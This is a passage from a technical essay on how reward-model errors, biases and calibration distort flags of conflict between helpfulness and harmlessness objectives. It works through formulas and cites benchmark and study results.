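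Other benchmarks give higher figures, but not always for pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has models pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 96.7% on safety, 84.6% on factuality, and 66.3% on following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A model that picks the correct response has ranked it above all three others, and a model that fails may still have ranked it above two of them. The Skywork model's pairwise accuracy is therefore between 96.7% and 98.9% on safety, and between 66.3% and 88.8% on precise instructions. It was still among the best models in mid-2026, when *Skill-RM* (2026) reported an average of 85.6% for it over three benchmarks, against 86.2% for the leading system.

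Models are less accurate when the right answer depends on the person asking. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can pick the response that suits a particular user, even the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scores below 76% in every domain.

The next table applies the formulas to a range of accuracies. It uses Wang and colleagues' two figures as if they came from separate models with independent errors, although a single model produced both. The 97% row is close to the best safety score on RewardBench 2.

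| Helpfulness and harmlessness accuracy | f | Real share of flags if 2% of pairs conflict | If 10% conflict | If 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63.2% and 64.5% (*Llama 2*) | 0.46 | 2% | 11% | 33% |
| 75% and 75% | 0.38 | 3% | 16% | 42% |
| 80.8% and 74.0% (Wang and colleagues) | 0.35 | 4% | 17% | 44% |
| 90% and 90% | 0.18 | 9% | 34% | 66% |
| 97% and 97% | 0.06 | 25% | 64% | 87% |

The base rate of conflicts matters as much as the models' accuracy. If only 2% of pairs conflict, three out of four flags are false even with two models that are 97% accurate. Much weaker models produce a smaller share of false flags on prompts chosen because they are likely to contain conflicts. The share of real conflicts that go unflagged always equals f, regardless of the base rate. It is about 6% for the 97% models and 38% for the 75% models.

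*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) scores every objective except harmlessness with fixed rules, because the errors of learned preference models would add noise. It scores harmlessness with a toxicity classifier. But few objectives can be reduced to a rule, and toxicity classifiers also make errors.

Reward models may be more accurate than they appear, because researchers measure accuracy against human labels, and people make mistakes and disagree. If a model is right 85% of the time and the labels are right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the model will agree with only 71% of the labels. Two such models would have an f of about 0.26, but calculating f from their measured accuracies would give 0.41. Wang and colleagues report that when several people rated the same HelpSteer2 responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, their ratings differed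 by at least 2 points for 43% of the responses. Some of those responses may have no correct rating, which is a different problem from noise.

### Close pairs

Benchmark accuracy can also be too optimistic, because benchmarks favour pairs with a clear winner. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues labelled a response for factuality only if two language models agreed about it, and made the safety section conservative where users might disagree. These choices make the labels more trustworthy but remove doubtful cases that an audit of ordinary data would include.

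A reward model gets close pairs wrong more often because a small error can reverse them. If the error in a model's margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the model wrongly orders 2% of pairs with a true margin of 2, 31% of pairs with a margin of 0.5, and 46% of pairs with a margin of 0.1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests the idea by evenly spacing the true scores of responses to the same prompt while keeping their order. Models trained on preferences generated from the evenly spaced scores were much more accurate, and the improvement was largest on the pairs that had originally been closest.

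Reward models can be much less accurate on difficult pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores from RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the length and formatting of answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gets 91.9% of the easy pairs right and 70.1% of the hard ones. Among pairs that contain no conflict, two models that each had these accuracies and made independent errors would flag 15% of the easy ones and 42% of the hard ones. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 drops from 88.9% to 42.1%, which is below chance, so random error alone can't explain it. A large drop isn't inevitable, since the strongest model in the comparison, trained on 40 million preference pairs, gets 93.5% of the hard pairs right.

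Accuracy also depends on the type of task. Tanwar and Atanasova's small helpfulness models chose the better response on 95.6% of one set of ordinary instructions. They did so on 23.5% of a set built so that the worse response looks attractive but answers a slightly different instruction. An average over both sets would not describe the models' accuracy on either one.

Using average accuracy can also make f look too high. Suppose two models are both 95% accurate on half the pairs and 55% accurate on the other half. Their average accuracy of 75% would give an f of 0.375, but the real figure is 0.295 because both models make most of their mistakes in the same half. Most of the false flags would also fall in that half. A developer who can sort pairs by difficulty or topic should therefore apply the formulas to each group separately.

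Close pairs are especially common for harmlessness, because most everyday requests have no harmful answer. If two recipes for lentil soup are equally safe, a harmlessness model that scores to many decimal places will still rank one above the other, and about half the time that ranking will contradict the helpfulness ranking.

### The 60% figure for HelpSteer2

This is relevant to the finding by Xu, Tong and colleagues that 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 fail reward consistency for helpfulness and harmlessness. The figure seems to show that the two values conflict in most of the pairs.

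Suppose the harmlessness score is pure noise and the helpfulness model ranks the chosen response higher 75% of the time. A pair passes only if both scores favour the chosen response, which happens in 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, of pairs. The other 62.5% fail even though there are no real conflicts, slightly more than Xu, Tong and colleagues found. These failures consist of the 50% of all pairs where the scores disagree, producing a conflict flag, and the 12.5% where both scores favour the rejected response.

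Xu, Tong and colleagues report the 60% figure without naming the reward models that produced it. Their default elsewhere is an implicit reward model, a language model trained with DPO that scores a response by how much more likely the training made it. In other experiments they use ArmoRM, the public reward model with several outputs. In one experiment they score only harmlessness and use the dataset's label as the helpfulness ranking. If they did the same for the 60% figure, a pure-noise harmlessness score would disagree with that label on only 50% of pairs, so random error could not explain the full 60%.

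The table gives the real conflict rate that a 60% failure rate would imply under different assumptions. The calculations all assume that the chosen response is the more helpful one and that the errors are independent.

| Helpfulness ranking | Harmlessness accuracy | Implied rate of real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate | 53% | 0% |
| 75% accurate | 75% | 43% |
| 90% accurate | 90% | 57% |
| From the dataset's label | 75% | 70% |

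So the same 60% could occur with no conflict at all or with conflict in most pairs. We can't tell which row is correct without knowing how accurate the harmlessness score is on these pairs.

The harmlessness model's accuracy on HelpSteer2 may be low, because HelpSteer2 is a helpfulness dataset and Xu, Tong and colleagues trained the model on PKU-SafeRLHF. They also mention that implicit reward models may generalize less well than explicit ones. In addition, two responses can differ very little in harmlessness. In one of their examples, from another dataset, a user asks how to get the most out of OpenAI's GPT. The response they count as better for harmlessness includes a reminder to respect the ethical guidelines, but leaving out the reminder would not have harmed anyone.

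But another of their experiments is hard to explain by noise alone. They took a model already trained for harmlessness and trained it further on either the consistent or the inconsistent pairs of a helpfulness dataset. Its rate of harmless responses stayed at about 91% with the consistent pairs but fell to 43% with the inconsistent ones. If the harmlessness score had been random, the two sets of pairs would have been similar and should have had similar effects. The experiment seems to have used UltraFeedback, because its results match those they report for that dataset elsewhere, so it is only indirect evidence about HelpSteer2.

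The score also may not have been measuring harm. It came from the same safety-trained model, so it reflects whatever that training made more likely, which might include short answers or a cautious tone. Training on pairs that go against those tendencies could weaken the model's refusals even if none of the answers were harmful.

Xu, Tong and colleagues argue that their method withstands noise because it relies on whether a pair is consistent, not on the exact scores. This is reasonable for building training data, and the method beat ordinary training with each of four reward models. But relying on consistency doesn't help with counting conflicts, because a small error can flip the sign of the margin in a close pair.

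### Flagging only large margins

One remedy is to record a flag only if the two models prefer opposite responses by a clear margin. A threshold of 0.3 would remove the flag on the second and third answers about siblings marrying, whose scores differ by only 0.1 and 0.2, and losing that flag would matter little.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, classifies predictions as true or false and as confident or unconfident. A prediction is confident if the plausible ranges of the two scores don't overlap. A threshold that drops unconfident predictions removes many errors, but it also removes correct rankings and keeps the confident errors.

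When Wang and colleagues dropped the 30% of RMB pairs about which their model was least certain, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. They judged certainty by how much the possible scores of the two responses overlapped, not by the raw margin.

One can apply their figures to 10,000 pairs with a 10% conflict rate, though they didn't study conflict flags. Suppose each model abstains on its least certain 30% of pairs, the two abstain independently, and real conflicts are as likely to be dropped as other pairs. Then 49% of the pairs get a ranking from both models.

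| | All pairs | Only pairs where both models are fairly certain |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflicts flagged | 648 | 352 |
| False conflicts | 3,171 | 1,246 |
| Real conflicts not flagged | 352 | 648 |
| Real share of flags | 17% | 22% |

The threshold removes 61% of the false flags but also 46% of the real ones, and most of the remaining flags are false. Stricter thresholds might do better, though the smaller gain on harmlessness suggests that the models make many of their errors there with high confidence.

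The lost conflicts may not be a random sample either. A threshold on margins mostly drops mild conflicts, which is fine for a developer looking for a few clear cases to examine. But it replaces one bias with another in estimates of how common conflicts are, because the count then depends on the threshold. Rogan and Gladen's correction still works in principle, but real conflicts and other pairs now have different error rates, so the developer has to measure both on labelled pairs.

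## How do shared biases hide real conflicts or invent false ones?

Two reward models can make related mistakes even if they are trained for different objectives. They may start from the same language model, learn from the same annotators, or respond to the same surface features of a text. Looking at more pairs doesn't average such errors away. Their effect on conflict flags depends on whether they push the two scores in the same direction or opposite directions.

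The medicine example shows both effects, if we treat its scores as the true values. Answer A gives a dose without warnings, and answer B says to ask a pharmacist. A scores 3.0 higher than B on helpfulness and 2.0 lower on harmlessness. If both models add 2.5 points for a confident tone, which A has and B lacks, the harmlessness model scores A 0.5 higher than B. Both models then rank A first, and comparing their rankings doesn't reveal the real conflict.

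Answer C, which gives the dose along with its conditions, beats A by 0.4 on helpfulness and by 2.3 on harmlessness. If the helpfulness model adds points for length and the harmlessness model takes 2.5 points off C for being longer, the harmlessness model scores A higher, and the pair is flagged as a conflict even though C is better on both objectives.

So errors in the same direction tend to hide conflicts, and errors in opposite directions tend to invent them.

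### Combining true values and errors

We can write each score as a true value plus an error. A model's reliability, L, is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from the true values. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the correlation between the scores for objectives A and B is

observed correlation = true correlation × sqrt(LA × LB) + error correlation × sqrt((1 − LA) × (1 − LB))

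Charles Spearman published the first term in 1904 for measurements with independent errors. The second term adds the effect of correlated errors. For scores that follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.6 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 78%, and a reliability of 0.5 to 75%. When two models are each 75% accurate, the observed correlation is the average of the true correlation between their values and the correlation between their errors.

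The next table gives two invented cases where both models have a reliability of 0.6. The last two rows come from assuming bell-shaped scores and applying the angle rule used for directions inside a reward model, with the correlation as the cosine of the angle.

| | Errors in the same direction | Errors in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Error correlation | +0.6 | −0.6 |
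| Contribution of the true values | −0.30 | +0.18 |
| Contribution of the errors | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Observed correlation | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Pairs where the objectives conflict | 67% | 40% |
| Pairs with a conflict flag | 52% | 52% |

A developer would see the same scores in both cases, even though at least 15% of all pairs are hidden conflicts in the first and at least 12% are false conflicts in the second.

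Knowing both models' reliabilities can still leave a wide range of possible true correlations between the objectives. With reliabilities of 0.6 and an observed correlation of −0.06, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.77 to +0.57, so the objectives could conflict on 31% to 78% of pairs. With reliabilities of 0.9 (about 90% accuracy), the range shrinks to −0.18 to +0.04, or 49% to 56% of pairs. Better models therefore limit how much correlated errors can distort the estimate, even when those errors are unknown.

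The formula also shows how much of a strong negative correlation could come from bias. Lee and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness models had a rank correlation of about −0.65, or an ordinary correlation of about −0.67 if the scores are normally distributed. If both models were 78% accurate, even perfectly opposed errors would leave a true correlation of −0.45, so the objectives would really conflict. Below about 70% accuracy, opposed errors could produce the entire correlation. Meta's two reward models for *Llama 2* were below that level when measured against human labels.

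This argument assumes that errors are unrelated to true values, which is probably false for helpfulness and harmlessness. A harmlessness model that rewards every refusal makes its largest errors on unnecessary refusals, such as the one about yogurt, which are also unhelpful. Its errors are therefore negatively correlated with true helpfulness, which adds another negative term to the formula. With reliabilities of 0.6, a correlation of −0.5 between the harmlessness errors and true helpfulness would lower the observed correlation by about another 0.24.

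### Why more scores don't settle it

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this problem for several judges of one objective. They write each judge's score as the response's quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error. The scores stay the same if we add an amount to each response's quality and subtract it from every judge's error. This amount can be anything that varies between responses and averages zero, such as how confident a response sounds compared with the others. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether confidence is part of quality or part of an error that all the judges share. The judges' disagreements still reveal the part of their errors that differs between judges.

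The argument extends to two objectives, although Afrin and Shihab don't take it there, and the result is worse. Judges of one objective share a single true value, so whatever we add to it we must subtract from all their errors. Helpfulness and harmlessness have separate true values, and we can move a different quantity for each. With one model per objective, two extreme accounts then fit any set of scores:

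- All the supposed errors are really part of the true values. Both models are perfect, and every conflict flag is real.
- The helpfulness score is the true value for both objectives. Whatever the harmlessness model adds is error, and every conflict flag is false.

The second account is absurd for a request about how to become a serial killer, but we know that from our understanding of harm, not from the scores. In less obvious cases, such as how bluntly to warn someone about a common painkiller, a developer has no such understanding to rely on and needs other evidence.

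### Evidence from outside the scores

That evidence can come from an anchor, such as human labels or an exact checker. Subtracting the anchor's value from a model's score estimates the model's error, and doing this for both objectives shows whether the errors are related. About 100 accurately labelled responses would be enough to estimate the error correlation in the table above to within about 0.13, which easily distinguishes +0.6 from −0.6.

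Real labels contain errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that if one noisy label serves as the anchor for several judges, its noise enters every judge's estimated error and looks exactly like an error the judges share. For *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings. The differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Noise in the human ratings could account for much of this correlation, and Kim and colleagues call such ratings subjective. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', two models with completely independent errors would have a correlation of 0.5.

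Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two anchors with independent errors, preferably anchors of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Because their errors are independent, the anchors' noise drops out of the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors.

For two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, a simpler but partial solution is to have different people label each one. If their mistakes are independent, the label noise doesn't affect the covariance between the two models' errors. It still inflates the size of each model's errors, so calculating a correlation requires a second label for each objective. If the same person gives both labels, liking a response can raise both, and the models will seem to share an error that is actually the labeller's.

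A controlled edit can also serve as outside evidence. If an edit makes a correct answer longer without changing its content, the true value should stay the same, so any change in a reward model's score is an error. This works only for features that don't matter to the objective. Adding a warning, for example, makes an answer longer but may also make it safer.

### Length

Researchers have studied length more than any other bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three helpfulness datasets and found correlations between score and length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. They also trained a harmlessness model on Anthropic's data, where the correlation was about −0.3. Because length correlates with the two kinds of score in opposite directions, helpfulness and harmlessness can appear to conflict when the models are only reacting to length.

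If length were the only link between a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with length, or between −0.17 and −0.22. The models would then rank 55% to 57% of pairs in opposite orders, compared with 50% if the scores were uncorrelated. Lee and colleagues' models did so for 74% of pairs, so length alone is a poor explanation for their result. This calculation gives only the order of magnitude because it combines correlations from models that scored different texts.

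Some of this effect may also be real conflict. Singhal and colleagues note that a short response, such as declining to answer, will often be harmless, while a long one may be more informative. They tried to remove the length bias by balancing the training data so that annotators' choices no longer favoured longer responses. On one dataset, the reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. Either the model had learned little besides length, or the balancing also removed useful information that came with length.

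Newer reward models have smaller and less predictable length biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five general-purpose reward models on maths problems. They compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one that was either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words). A model with no length bias would choose the correct answer equally often in both versions. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, favoured the padded version, while several newer ones penalised it, probably because their developers overcorrected for the old bias. Two current models can therefore have opposite length biases even if both score the same objective.

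Across RewardBench 2 prompts, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for the best-known Skywork model. But within single prompts, where conflict flags apply, its absolute value averaged only 0.10 over the five models. If two models had correlations with length of +0.10 and −0.10, length alone would produce a correlation of −0.01 between their scores, which would hardly change the number of flags. Length could still matter for particular pairs, such as a one-line refusal and a full page of advice. Fein and colleagues didn't test models trained only for harmlessness, whose scores may favor short answers more strongly.

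Biases in the same direction appear when one model scores many objectives. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe such a model, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Its 19 outputs are all computed from the same frozen network. They report that most of the objectives are "highly correlated with verbosity", but don't give the correlations. To correct this, they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective's score, chosen to make the adjusted score's correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset.

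Correcting for verbosity can help or harm a conflict audit. Suppose two objectives have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.7 with verbosity. Before the correction, they rank a third of pairs in opposite orders. After it, their correlation drops to about 0.02 and they disagree on almost half. The correction has revealed hidden conflicts if verbosity is a bias, but it has created false ones if thorough answers are better on both objectives. We can't tell which is true from the scores, which is the identification problem again.

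Correcting one bias can also leave related ones in place. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length while training a small language model against a Skywork reward model. The answers became shorter, but more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. They prove that no measurement on a fixed test set, even with access to the true reward, can distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias elsewhere during training.

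An audit of existing responses is less exposed to this problem. On a fixed set of responses, the standard correction removes the score's linear dependence on length without changing its dependence on other features, so it adds no new bias. But a preference for a confident tone remains, and the right amount to subtract may differ for responses from another language model.

### Confidence, flattery and refusal

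Fein and colleagues found some biases that ran in the same direction in all five reward models they tested. When they added an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. Suppose a developer uses two such models, one to score helpfulness and the other truthfulness. Readers may like a confident but unsupported claim more than an honest "probably", so the two values may conflict. But if both models penalise the hedge, both may prefer the claim, and the developer won't see a disagreement over the two answers.

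A bias towards agreeing with the user could hide conflicts in the same way. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could answer correctly. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A linear correction that reduced this bias also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. This bias is therefore harder to remove than length bias, and it affects one of the conflicts developers most want to find, the one between pleasing people and telling them the truth.

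Refusals are more likely to produce false conflicts than to hide real ones. Among the ten best reward models on *RMB*, those that do well on helpfulness tend to rank lower on harmlessness, and vice versa. *RMB* suggests that the models may be learning superficial styles, because helpfulness data favours detailed answers and harmlessness data favours refusals. Since the benchmark doesn't reward harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, a perfect model could do well on both. But a ranking of ten strong models is weak evidence, and some models may have had more training data for one objective.

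Reward models may also favour the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues found that reward correlated only weakly with how typical a response was of a given language model, at about 0.1 on average, but the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some. If the two responses in a pair come from different language models, this preference could change both margins at once.

### Values inherited from the base model

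After preference training, a reward model keeps some of what its base model, the language model it started from, had already learned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, which psychologists call agency, more strongly than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models more strongly favoured words about love and relationships, or communion. The differences were of medium size (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently reward models ranked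 words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. It took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, and even that many didn't close the gap with models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Other researchers had trained a pair of Llama and Gemma reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, using a method that preserves more of the base model, and those two still showed a large gap.

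These models score a single objective, but the result also matters for pairs of models. If a developer builds its helpfulness and harmlessness models on the same base, both may inherit the same preference for personal freedom. The harmlessness model would then be too lenient toward an answer that lets an adult take risks with her own medicine, and a real conflict could go undetected. If the helpfulness model were built on Llama and the harmlessness model on Gemma, their inherited preferences would differ, and some flags might reflect the difference between the base models instead of the difference between the objectives.

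Nobody has shown how large either effect is for conflict flags. The experiments used one-word answers, and a preference for the word "freedom" may have little influence on the choice between two paragraphs about ibuprofen, though Christian and colleagues mention earlier tests in which longer responses showed the same general pattern. Their results give developers good reason to record which base model each reward model comes from, and to check whether flags on questions about personal choice change when the base model changes.

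### Common mistakes and common labels

Language models from different companies also make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had guessed. In that larger set, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, as did having the same architecture. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes even when they shared neither.

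Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They had nine language models judge other models' answers without access to the correct ones. Even after accounting for accuracy, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

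In both studies the models did the same task, so the figures can't be used to estimate the error correlation between a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model. But the studies do suggest that getting the two reward models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. They also suggest that if one language model labels the data for both objectives, its preference for answers like its own can bias both reward models in the same direction.

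Human labels raise a similar problem. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public reward model before and after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In 26% of pairs, the trained model still preferred the response that the human annotator had rejected. GPT-4 labeled the same pairs separately. It agreed with the human on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the human both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed both times.

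The two AI models may share a view of what is helpful and harmless that differs from the annotators'. Or the annotators may have made mistakes on those pairs, and both AI models were right. Revel and colleagues find support for both explanations, since they also trace part of the disagreement to ambiguous data. A third set of labels, from people who didn't see the original choices, would help decide between them.

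With other features held constant, the trained reward model in the same study scored a harmless text 2.09 points higher than a harmful one. It also scored an eloquent text 0.81 points higher than one that wasn't, down from 1.40 before training. If a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model both favor eloquence, a well-written dangerous answer can win on both scores.

If one person labels the same pairs for both objectives, the two sets of labels are more likely to share errors, so it's safer to give the two tasks to different people.

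### Do shared neurons show a conflict between values?

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the conflict inside the reward models. From each of six small language models in the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families, they trained a helpfulness model, a harmlessness model and a mixed model that learned both objectives. They trained each one three times, for 54 models in total. For each objective, they then selected the tenth of neurons (individual units of the network) with the highest average activation on that objective's data.

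The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half of these neurons, while random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. Tanwar and Atanasova switched off different groups of neurons in the mixed model to test what the shared ones do.

| Neurons switched off | Change on harmlessness tasks (points) | Change on helpfulness tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both objectives | −10.0 | −4.4 |
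| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

In a second experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activations of the shared neurons from each single-objective model into the mixed model. They scored each task +1 if the two copies changed the result in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average score was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks, both averages were close to zero. They conclude that the two objectives compete for the same neurons.

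The copying experiment is the best evidence for that conclusion, at least on harmlessness tasks. The overlap is weaker evidence because all three kinds of model start from the same language model, and neurons that are highly active on almost any text would appear on both lists whatever the objectives were. Switching off such neurons would also do the most damage. A better comparison would be with reward models trained on two unrelated objectives from the same starting point.

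Tanwar and Atanasova also found that switching off the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness model raised its average accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 5 points. They interpret this as a sign that those neurons suppress harmlessness, but a simpler explanation is that the damage made the model less decisive. On all eight harmlessness tasks, switching off either single-objective model's own neurons moved its accuracy toward chance. The helpfulness model's accuracy rose where it had been very low and fell where it had been high.

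Even if the objectives compete for neurons, the values may not conflict. Anthropic's two sets of labels cover different prompts, so the two objectives rarely require opposite rankings of the same pair. A network that could distinguish an ordinary request from an attack could learn both. If the competition comes from the network rather than the values, it should shrink as the network grows, as it does in the SmolLM2 family.

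| Base model | Average accuracy of the two separate models | Accuracy of the mixed model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 |

The GPT-2 models don't follow this pattern, since the largest has a gap of 5.9 points, though its results varied most between training runs. But Bai and colleagues' mixed model also worked better the larger it was.

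The study is therefore mostly evidence about how small networks represent two objectives at once. It is still useful for interpreting conflict flags from a model with several outputs, because interference inside the network could create or remove flags for reasons unrelated to the objectives.

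## What does calibration guarantee about a conflict flag?

A conflict flag records which response each model prefers, but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each margin into a probability, and a developer could use these probabilities to separate likely conflicts from doubtful ones. How well this works depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

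### Measuring calibration on preference pairs

If a helpfulness model is calibrated, then among all the pairs where it gives response 1 an 80% chance, annotators prefer response 1 in 80%. The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the pairs into bins by stated probability, such as 70% to 80%, and compare each bin with the annotators' choices:

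ECE = sum over bins of (share of all pairs in the bin) × |average stated probability − share of pairs where response 1 won|

A model that says 80% for every pair but is right about only 70% of them has an ECE of 0.10.

Preference data need an extra step, because datasets store each pair as a chosen and a rejected response. If response 1 is always the chosen one, it wins 100% of the pairs in every bin, and a model that correctly predicts 80% looks miscalibrated. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) solves this by entering every pair twice, once in each order, so that response 1 wins exactly half the time. *RewardUQ* does the same. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) instead took the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence, which gives the same overall error but covers only 50% to 100%.

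A low ECE doesn't mean that a model can tell which response in a pair is better. If every pair appears in both orders, a model that always assigns 50% has an ECE of zero. Shen and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. When they deliberately flipped 30% of the training labels in UltraFeedback, the ECE on RewardBench, a benchmark outside the training data, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The flips pulled the model's probabilities toward 50%, which lowered the ECE because the original model was overconfident. Models trained on the flipped data still kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy on UltraFeedback's own test pairs.

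*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also warns that constant predictions can have a perfect ECE. It adds the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A model that always predicts 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that always gives one response a 90% chance, and is right 90% of the time, scores 0.09. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second is useful for finding conflicts.

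### From two probabilities to a conflict probability

Let pA be the probability that response 1 wins on helpfulness, and pB the probability that it wins on harmlessness. If the two outcomes are independent, they point in opposite directions with probability

conflict probability = pA(1 − pB) + pB(1 − pA)

The same formula can be written as 0.5 − 2(pA − 0.5)(pB − 0.5), which shows that the conflict probability is above 50% exactly when the models rank the two responses in opposite orders. It is exactly 50% whenever either model's probability is 50%, regardless of the other's.

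The next table includes two pairs from the medicine example. Answer A gives a dose without warnings, B says to ask a pharmacist, and C gives a dose with its conditions.

| Response 1 wins on helpfulness | Response 1 wins on harmlessness | Flag? | Conflict probability if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | Yes | 90.5% | 90% to 100% |
| 55% | 5% | Yes | 54.5% | 50% to 60% |
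| 95% (A against B) | 12% | Yes | 84% | 83% to 93% |
| 60% (C against A) | 91% | No | 42% | 31% to 49% |
| 50% | 50% | No | 50% | 0% to 100% |

The first two rows get the same flag, although a conflict is very likely in one and only slightly more likely than not in the other. The choice between C and A gets no flag, but still has a 42% conflict probability because the helpfulness model barely prefers C.

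The last column drops the assumption of independence. If q is the chance that response 1 wins on both objectives, the conflict probability is pA + pB − 2q. Since q is at most the smaller of pA and pB, and at least the larger of 0 and pA + pB − 1, the conflict probability lies between |pA − pB| and the smaller of pA + pB and 2 − pA − pB.

The width of this range is twice the more confident model's doubt, meaning the probability it gives to the response it considers less likely to be better. If that model gives one response a 95% chance, the range is 10 percentage points wide, whatever the other model's probability is. Dependence therefore matters little for pairs where at least one model is confident and calibrated. When both models give 50%, the range is 100 percentage points wide, so the probabilities provide no information about conflict.

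Recalibrating a model usually doesn't change its flags. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's margins by one positive number, chosen to fit held-out labels. This can change a conflict probability a lot, but it never changes the sign of a margin, so a false flag remains, though with a more accurate probability.

### Why calibrating each model isn't enough

Suppose a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model each give response 1 a 75% chance of being preferred on the same 100 pairs, and annotators prefer response 1 on exactly 75 of them for each objective. Both models are perfectly calibrated on these pairs. The labels never conflict if the 25 exceptions are the same for both objectives, but they conflict on 50 pairs if the exceptions are all different. The formula predicts 37.5 conflicts in both cases. The exceptions might coincide because both models share an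 error, such as a preference for a confident tone.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about a single ranking of several items. In one of its examples, all six orders of three items are equally likely. A model gives a third of the probability to one order, a third to its exact reverse, and a twelfth to each of the other four. It correctly gives each item a 50% chance of ranking above any other, so it is calibrated on every pair, but its probabilities for the complete orders are all wrong. A conflict flag instead combines two rankings of two responses, but errors can cancel in the same way when one checks each ranking separately.

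They also distinguish strong calibration from a weaker kind that averages over different situations. In their weather example, a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of days. It rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, so the forecasts are right on average but wrong for each kind. A harmlessness model's 30% predictions might likewise be right on average, but too high on requests for weapons and too low on requests for recipes. To calibrate the conflict probability itself, a developer has to compare predicted conflicts with observed ones on pairs labeled for both objectives, such as the pairs Dai and colleagues collected.

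Even then, a calibrated conflict probability predicts whether annotators' labels will conflict, which may differ from whether the objectives conflict. If response 1 is better on both objectives, but annotators recognise this only 75% of the time on each, independently, the correct probability of conflicting labels is 37.5%, although the probability of a real value conflict is zero.

### What a probability near 50% means

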